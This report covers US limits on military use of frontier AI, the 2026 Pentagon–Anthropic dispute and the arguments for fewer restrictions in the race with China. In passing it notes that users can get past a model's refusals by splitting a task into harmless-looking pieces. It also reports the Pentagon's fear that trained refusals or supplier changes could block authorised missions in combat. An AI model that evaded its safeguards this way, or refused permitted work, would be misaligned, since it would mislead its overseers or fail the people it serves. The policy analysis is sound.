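# US limits on military use of frontier AI and the competition with China

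## Military uses of frontier AI and the kinds of limits on them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Private companies build nearly all of them, and the US armed forces and intelligence agencies buy access. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In June 2026 President Donald Trump directed the national security agencies to make frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" (White House, 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*).

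China is also building military AI, and the American debate about limits is largely about that rivalry. The questions are which limits the United States should relax when a competitor may not accept the same ones, and who decides: the president, Congress, the courts, the Pentagon, or the company that built the model.

### What the models do

The Pentagon did not specify the missions for its 2025 contracts, but Albon lists intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection among the areas where it wants AI. In intelligence analysis, a model can translate forty thousand intercepted messages and pull out the thirty that mention a particular port. In planning, a staff officer can ask a model for several ways to get fuel to a brigade after a bridge is lost, with the trucks and hours each would take. In cyber operations, a model can search the code of software an adversary runs for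 a flaw that would let an operator in. To support targeting, it can compare today's satellite images with last week's, flag a vehicle that looks like a missile launcher, and add it to a list for an officer to approve or reject.

AI support for targeting is well past the trial stage. The Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, became a formal Pentagon programme in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Brianna Rosen, who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that armed forces already use AI to generate targets and support decisions in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. She also cites reports that the Pentagon relied extensively on Anthropic's model, Claude, in its 2026 war with Iran.

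Much of the military's other use of AI is office work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon began testing AI for classifying and declassifying its documents. Few people object to such work, and the dispute is over two other uses.

### Autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a U.S. Department of Defense directive, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The definition depends on what the person does, regardless of the hardware. If a crew picks out a flotilla and fires a homing missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last few miles, because people chose that group of ships. If the crew sends a drone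 to circle over a valley and strike any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because under the directive a type of tank does not count as a target that an operator has selected. The drone would still be autonomous if a supervisor could override it.

Software makes it harder to decide which systems meet the directive's definition. CSIS argues that a program that assigns targets to a fleet of drones can "select and engage" in the directive's sense, and that the Pentagon should rewrite the definition to cover such programs explicitly. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants an update and treats the lack of agreement about the term as a critical gap. A model that only ranks candidates for an officer to approve falls outside the definition because the officer still selects the target, but that approval is a weaker check when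 the officer has less time to review the candidates. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Mass domestic surveillance means collecting or analysing information about large numbers of people inside the country without individual suspicion. Buying the location records of every phone in a city and using a model to work out who went to which meeting would qualify, but a wiretap on one suspect under a warrant would not. The definition includes analysis because an agency could previously hold records on millions of people but had staff to examine only a few of them, and a model removes that constraint.

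The White House memorandum bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which is narrower than a ban on mass surveillance. Existing law has gaps, and where it permits bulk analysis, the memorandum does too. Restricting a ban to "domestic" surveillance also narrows it. Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners, which American allies resent.

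### Five kinds of limit

A usage limit is a rule in law, policy or contract that forbids a particular use of an AI model. The legal rules come from the Constitution and statutes. A model's trained behaviour can stop a use just as effectively, so it belongs in the same comparison even though it is not a rule.

| Limit | Who can change it | How fast | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states, by amendment; courts, by interpretation | Years, often decades | Courts, if someone with standing sues |
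| Statute | Congress and the president, or Congress alone over a veto | Months to years | Courts, inspectors general, Congress through funding |
| Pentagon policy | The president, the defense secretary or the deputy secretary | Days for a memo, months or more for a directive | Officials and commanders inside the department |
| Contract term | The agency and the company, by agreement | Days to months | The agency and the company |
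| Trained behaviour | The company, or an agency that holds the model and can retrain it | Days to months | No one in each case; the model complies or refuses |

The constitutional limits on military AI apply mostly to surveillance. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and neither a contract nor a statute can override that ban. But someone has to sue before a court can enforce it, and people seldom learn that an intelligence agency has run a model over their records. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to fund and regulate the armed forces and makes the president their commander, but it has no rule on how a missile may select its target.

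Congress can make statutes as specific as it likes. It usually legislates on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few bills Congress must pass every year, and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 version. Many of these speed up adoption. Others require the Pentagon to write its own standards, which leaves the real decision to Pentagon policy.

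The plan for a new military command suggests that a defense secretary can do a good deal without a statute. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A command of that rank needs authorisation from Congress, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The officials in charge still planned for it to start work on 1 October 2027, and wrote that if legislation does not come, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The statute still matters, because delegated authorities may not cover everything the planners want.

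Policy can change quickly because the body it binds also writes it, although the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and did not replace it until January 2023. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive again and ordered annual reviews after that. Outsiders have little influence over these policies. Under its last clause, the memorandum creates no right that a person could enforce in court, which is standard wording in presidential orders, and Rosen stresses that the directive is likewise internal policy, not statute.

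Contract terms let a company set limits that no legislature has enacted, but only for as long as both sides want them. When the Pentagon hired Anthropic in July 2025, it accepted the company's usage restrictions. In January 2026, Rosen recounts, a department strategy memo required an "any lawful use" clause in all contracts within 180 days, and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic followed. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, so the contract no longer adds a separate limit and the company has to rely on the others. Policy is a weak limit because the Pentagon can rewrite its directives by itself, and a use that the old directive prohibited may have been lawful even before the change.

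Contract terms are hard for a company to enforce. It has to discover a breach, which is difficult when the work is classified, and then sue or cut off service. To prevent such cut-offs, the White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable a system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with waivers of up to a year where an agency cannot do without the supplier.

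The bar on unapproved changes also covers trained behaviour. Companies use examples and feedback to train a model to answer some requests and refuse others. These refusals take effect at the moment of use, even inside a classified network, so they do not depend on anyone discovering a breach afterwards. However, they are the least dependable of the five limits. A model usually cannot verify who is asking or why. A user can sometimes get past a refusal by splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces, and an analyst with a legitimate question about explosives may get an unintended refusal. A company can train a government version that refuses less, but under the memorandum it could not train one that refuses more without approval.

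### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, does not ban them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, says the directive does not require a "human in the loop" either, meaning a person who must approve each attack. The 2023 version kept that approach. The 90-day deadline for its successor passed in early September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

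The central standard in the 2023 directive is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also reports that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The loose wording has some merit because it can cover very different situations. The crew of a ship under attack by forty missiles has no time to approve each shot, so the relevant judgment is the captain's decision to switch the defences on. A strike on a building in a city allows more time and calls for more judgment. But wording this loose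 also gives reviewers little basis for rejecting a weapon.

The directive limits autonomous weapons mainly through its approval process. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it cannot, it will stop or ask an operator for more input. They also check the test results and the legal review. If engineers later change the algorithms or intended targets so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon, it must go through the whole process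 again. This requirement could matter a good deal for weapons whose software is updated often.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised autonomous defences that protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones, provided they fire at objects and not at people. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or anything that is not a weapon system. Those two exclusions apply to most current military uses of frontier models, including finding software flaws and sorting intercepts.

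The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need" at the request of one of the officials who would have conducted it. The waiver covers the review and its checklist. The weapon must still meet the human judgment standard, the separate testing requirements and the law of war, but fewer people check that it does.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, defended the existing procedures on military grounds in a letter to Hegseth a week after the White House ordered the rewrite. He argues that weapons fielded in haste could kill American troops or allied civilians, and that an adversary might deliberately provoke such an accident to get the host country to close its bases to US forces. Bills in Congress would put the review process into statute so that a secretary could not rewrite it.

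It is hard to judge how strict the process has been in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to require the review, or the deputy secretary had waived it for those that were. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked again, the department declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

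## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, under two limits that later caused the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the undisputed facts. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. The terms let agencies analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but they "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

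At the time, the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security problem. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. It reached those systems through Palantir, which makes the Maven software. The military used the OpenAI, Google and xAI models only on unclassified systems.

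### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage limit and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" (also worded "any lawful use"). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. From 4 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael had less room to compromise after Hegseth's strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 made the clause mandatory.

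Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability but it had not accepted. Better models would weaken this objection but strengthen his objection to surveillance. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

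The Pentagon's main complaint was about control. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official argued that both categories contain a large grey area, and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. For example, analysts might want to run purchased phone-location records through Claude to find out who has been photographing a naval base. The search would have a legitimate purpose but would cover everyone who walked past, so somebody would have to decide whether it counts as mass surveillance.

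Michael later told the court that, at the meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. He called this an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court described the same proposal as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Both descriptions are fair, because an exception procedure makes a contract more flexible but could also leave a commander waiting for the company's answer during an operation.

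Relations worsened after American forces used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. The senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether Claude had been used. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters. The court considered an incident of this kind, without naming the operation, and could not tell whether the executive's concern was ethical, legal or technical. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

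### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

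Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* explains that one provision lets the president require companies to put government orders first when national defence needs them. Others provide loans and incentives for producing critical goods, and allow voluntary agreements with industry. A priority order is usually used to make a factory supply the army before its commercial customers, but the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms.

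Whether the act reaches that far is unsettled. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways". Demanding the existing model under a contract without the two prohibitions would look fairly close to an ordinary order. Demanding that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would be a bigger step, because the company would have to make something it does not sell. The question never reached a court. Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the designation.

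Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential. The Pentagon could reply that the threats were alternatives, and that relying on an essential supplier it cannot command is a risk. That reply is reasonable if the Pentagon is worried that Anthropic might withdraw its service, but it fails if the worry is sabotage, because forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the model would increase the danger.

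All sides cited competition with China. Axios reports that Hegseth wanted to use AI in everything the military does, and to do so faster and more effectively than adversaries such as China. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it had argued for strong export controls on chips. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using the act against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it and weaken the country's position against China.

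On 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, repeated the demand in public: "Allow the Pentagon to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes." According to Zeale, Michael added that mass domestic surveillance is already unlawful, so the department would never engage in it. If so, a written ban would have restricted the department little in practice, and it objected to letting a supplier write the rule and argue over borderline cases. The Pentagon offered late compromises, but Anthropic said they were "paired with legalese" that let the military disregard the safeguards, according to CBS News.

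Amodei refused the same day, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He accepted that the department could choose another contractor and promised to help with a smooth handover if it did. Toropin and O'Brien (2026) reported that Anthropic also said it was not withdrawing from the talks.

### The ban and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

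A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude in its civilian business. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised such an order, and the Pentagon narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts.

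Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the State Department, the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon followed. The military could not move as fast. A few hours after Trump's order, American forces launched a major air attack on Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, according to TechBriefly (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The phase-out allowed this use, but the timing shows how deeply the military had built Claude into its operations.

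The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael signed a memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth made the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. The Pentagon relied on two laws, section 3252 of Title 10 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, including as a subcontractor, to address the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert those systems. Amodei said on 5 March that companies could still use Claude on work unrelated to Pentagon contracts, The Jerusalem Post reported.

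Michael's memorandum gives the government's reasons. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", had asked for an approval role, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press while private talks continued. It had also questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He concluded from this that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic answered that it has no access to a model once the military deploys it, and the government no longer contests this.

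Negotiations continued after the designation. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth's determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." The court found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of a hostile company and an unacceptable risk. He may have expected that a signed contract would let the Pentagon withdraw the designation. If so, the designation was at least partly a bargaining tool, which fits poorly with the sabotage rationale.

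Defence contractors began dropping Claude before the details were clear. An investor in defence start-ups said ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

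### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

All three companies had already agreed to lift their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified work. That was a small concession because, as one person told Axios, people mostly used the models there to make PowerPoint slides. The Pentagon insisted on the same clause for classified work, which was the harder question. xAI accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, according to Axios's sources. In February OpenAI said it would need a new or modified agreement to enter classified systems, and Google declined to comment. According to Axios, a person involved in the negotiations admitted that the public quarrel with Anthropic helped the Pentagon show the other three companies what to expect in their own talks.

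OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third, against AI-powered social credit systems. eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* reports that officials said the deal allowed "all lawful purposes". Which description is more accurate depends on the wording of the contract. More than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed an open letter urging their companies to insist on the same limits as Anthropic. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

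On 1 May the Pentagon announced another round of AI contracts, none of them to Anthropic. The winners included SpaceX, which by then owned the Grok models that xAI had built, and Reflection AI, a start-up that had not yet announced a commercial product, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Reflection could not have replaced Claude that spring, so the Pentagon was evidently also trying to widen its choice of suppliers.

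### The replacement of Claude

The Pentagon knew that replacing Claude would be hard. In February the senior official who complained to Axios about Anthropic conceded that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 2 April she issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A week earlier a California judge had blocked the ban and one of the designations but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

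The order moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force did not issue its own version, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to tell its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. The laboratory said it needed the four weeks between then and the department-wide deadline for administrative work and contract changes. Even finding every use was difficult, because software companies build on one another's products. A contractor might not know that a tool it uses to summarise maintenance reports sends the text to Claude.

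Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, and that he expected to finish that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He had an obvious interest in calling the change a success, and he cited users' impressions rather than test results.

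Another official told Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed GenAI.mil, which could not run agents or work inside an email inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Claude performs against its replacements. Michael also said that, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model because any supplier might fall behind. That is a good argument for having several suppliers, but not for excluding Anthropic.

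Not all of the government broke with Anthropic. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. But the Pentagon did not change its position. In early September, after the California judge ruled for Anthropic, Michael posted that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

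On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its speech about AI safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The two sides have announced no settlement or new contract since then.

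## The case for fewer restrictions while rivals build military AI

The Trump administration had argued for lifting limits on military AI before it fell out with Anthropic. The argument is that AI may decide future wars and that China can direct its companies to serve its armed forces. On this view, falling behind would harm the United States more than fielding imperfect systems, and China would not match American restraint. A supplier's limit could also hinder troops in the middle of a fight, and elected leaders, not companies, are accountable for what happens there. Some of these claims are about whether a limit should exist and others are only about who should set it, so a reader can accept one half of the argument and reject the other.

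### The race with China

In the introduction to its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House wrote that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and other passages make clear that the main opponent is China, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’*. It compared the contest to the space race and wrote that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the military benefits.

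About 19 of the plan's recommendations name the Pentagon, and five of them concern its internal operations. The White House wanted a "virtual proving ground" for AI and autonomous systems, war colleges that double as centres of AI research, better-trained staff, a list of tasks to automate, and priority access to commercial computing in wartime. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it wrote that the country "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to stay pre-eminent, and required in the same sentence that this use be "secure and reliable". The White House also acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed a research programme to address this under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and asked agencies to keep refining the Pentagon's "Responsible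 AI" guidance, much of which dates from the Biden administration.

Supporters of fewer limits often treat the military importance of AI as settled. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls it "a decisive element of military power". Participants in a debate at Harvard's Belfer Center were less sure, pointing out that American strategy assumes a technological lead will automatically become a military one (*Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*). A navy with the best model in the world still needs missiles, fuel and trained crews. But if there is even a modest chance that AI would decide a war over Taiwan, coming second could do the United States great harm. That is a good reason to adopt AI widely, but it counts against a particular usage limit only if the forbidden use could decide the war.

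One argument for fewer restrictions is that Beijing has more political power over its companies than Washington has over American ones. FPRI (2026), the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia, describes state-directed projects, competitions and purchasing that repeatedly turn civilian AI into military capability. An American president mostly has to buy what he wants, and nobody knows whether the Defense Production Act would have let him compel Anthropic. A company's refusal therefore constrains Washington in a way that may not apply to Beijing, though this does not show how much the Chinese military gets from Chinese companies. FPRI thinks the Pentagon could overtake China by learning faster, integrating new systems faster and replacing what does not work. It does not conclude that the United States should copy China. The Belfer Center's participants also counted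 the market economy as an American advantage. If they are right, Washington cannot easily have the benefits of independent companies without accepting that one will sometimes refuse its requests.

The remaining claim is that China will not reward restraint. Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that unilateral withdrawal would be dangerous because the PLA is investing aggressively in the same capabilities, including intelligence fusion, missile defence and cyber operations. The article also criticised the alternative of letting one company write the rules, calling it "a regulatory vacuum". The disagreement is not really about whether to compete, since Anthropic also wants to preserve America's lead over China.

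### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War (2026) turned this reasoning into orders on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth signed a six-page strategy for making the military an "AI-first" fighting force. He aimed to spread the leading American models throughout the department, remove bureaucratic barriers, and concentrate investment where the country is already strong, such as in computing, private capital and two decades of combat data. Hegseth never names China in the unclassified text, but writes of "adversaries" and "a race". He starts from the view that the American military is ahead and must build on its lead.

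Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" were meant to show the rest of the department how fast it should move. Three are for combat. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technologists to find ways of fighting with and against AI, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Two are for intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is meant to replace fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure". The last two are GenAI.mil, which gives AI models to three million staff, and Enterprise Agents, which automates office work.

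Hegseth attached a deadline to almost everything:

| Deadline | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 7 days after a refusal | Any office that denies the Pentagon's AI office data must justify the denial |
| 30 days | Services, commands and agencies each name at least three AI projects to follow the first seven; components hand over their data catalogues; service chiefs and combatant commanders each appoint an AI lead |
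| 60 days | Components submit plans for hiring AI talent |
| 90 days | The AI office sets benchmarks for model "objectivity" |
| 180 days | Procurement officials put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services |
| Six months | The seven projects hold their first demonstrations |
| 30 days after each public release | The department has the newest models in service |
| Every month | Projects report on progress, and a Barrier Removal Board meets |

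The "any lawful use" instruction is in a paragraph headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", where Hegseth redefines the "Responsible AI" that the Action Plan had kept. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The 180-day period ended on 8 July. The instruction covers every contract for AI services, and it applies whether a limit would hinder the military greatly or hardly at all.

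In the memorandum's best-known sentence, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not estimate either risk or define alignment, which usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its builders and users intend. Michael put the case for speed more simply, saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

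Hegseth is probably right about a lot of military work. Suppose a model plans supply convoys in an hour instead of three days, but sends one truck in a hundred to the wrong depot. The army should use it now, because drivers will notice the mistakes and engineers can correct them. But if a model that proposes targets wrongly marks one building in a hundred as a command post, people may die before anyone notices. Hegseth applies the sentence to both jobs, even though an error rate that is acceptable for supply planning is far too high for targeting.

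The Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where it should look for "blockers". He does not mention Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the board could waive any of the directive's requirements for autonomous weapons, but nothing in the wording excludes them.

A later strategy for warships and Marine units repeats the claim about speed and alignment, according to The Decoder. It calls for running language models and AI agents aboard ship, where they would have to work even if communications were jammed or cut off. An "AI War Council" would approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. Preparing those decisions in peacetime is sensible, since a crew under attack cannot wait for a council to decide. However, when a ship loses contact with headquarters, most of the people who could notice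 a model misbehaving can no longer monitor it.

### Supplier limits in a crisis

Michael's main argument concerns emergencies. He told Pirate Wires (2026), a technology and politics publication, that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do" in Anthropic's contract. He said the terms forbade, among other things, using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. He spent three months putting scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base while the soldiers are asleep, and only an AI-directed laser can shoot them down in time. In another, a hypersonic missile is 90 seconds away and no human operator can tell the warhead from the decoys. The second scenario matters for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield that would put some interceptors in orbit.

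Michael has described Anthropic's answer to the missile case in different ways. In a podcast in early March, he recalled the company saying, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that", according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. That same week he told Pirate Wires that Anthropic might allow an exception but wanted a call each time. By August he was describing a longer window of two minutes and giving the answer as just "call me", according to the podcast transcript in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic called the phone call story "patently false". Michael says that 20 people in the room could confirm it. The exchange did anger him, as Albergotti reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026), well before the ban.

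Michael's argument does not depend on who is right about the call. He says that even if Anthropic had granted every exception at once, he could not list every future case for a department of three million people. This is a real difficulty with any contract that forbids things in advance, because the parties write the terms in peacetime and neither may foresee the case that matters. CDR Salamander, a blogger who helped plan operations at NATO's headquarters in Kabul, compares Anthropic's terms to the "national caveats" that allied governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. He describes a district with 2,500 allied soldiers where a commander could send only 100 into combat, because the other soldiers' governments did not let them leave the base.

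The scenarios support Michael's case less well than his general point does. In both, the AI fires at machines, not people. Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review when they protect a base, although an interceptor in orbit might not qualify. Michael himself says Anthropic was willing to allow such defences, so the parties could have written an exemption into the contract. The 25 pages were also the old terms. By the time talks broke down, Anthropic had dropped all but two of its restrictions, which leaves far fewer unforeseen cases, though it is still hard to say exactly where "lethal autonomous warfare" begins. None of the emergencies involves surveillance of Americans, the subject of the other restriction.

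A refusal by the model would be harder to deal with in a crisis than a contract term, which a commander could breach and argue about later. Michael recalled telling Hegseth what might happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during a fight (Fortune, 2026). On CNBC he objected to a company's policy preference being "baked into the model" (Gizmodo, *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*). In September a federal appeals court found this fear reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing work that the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). A month earlier the US District Court for the Northern District of California had called the government's record "slim". Testing any supplier's model on realistic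 missions before a war would catch some refusals, and the Pentagon needs to do that under any contract because a model can also refuse by mistake.

### The argument against a supplier's veto

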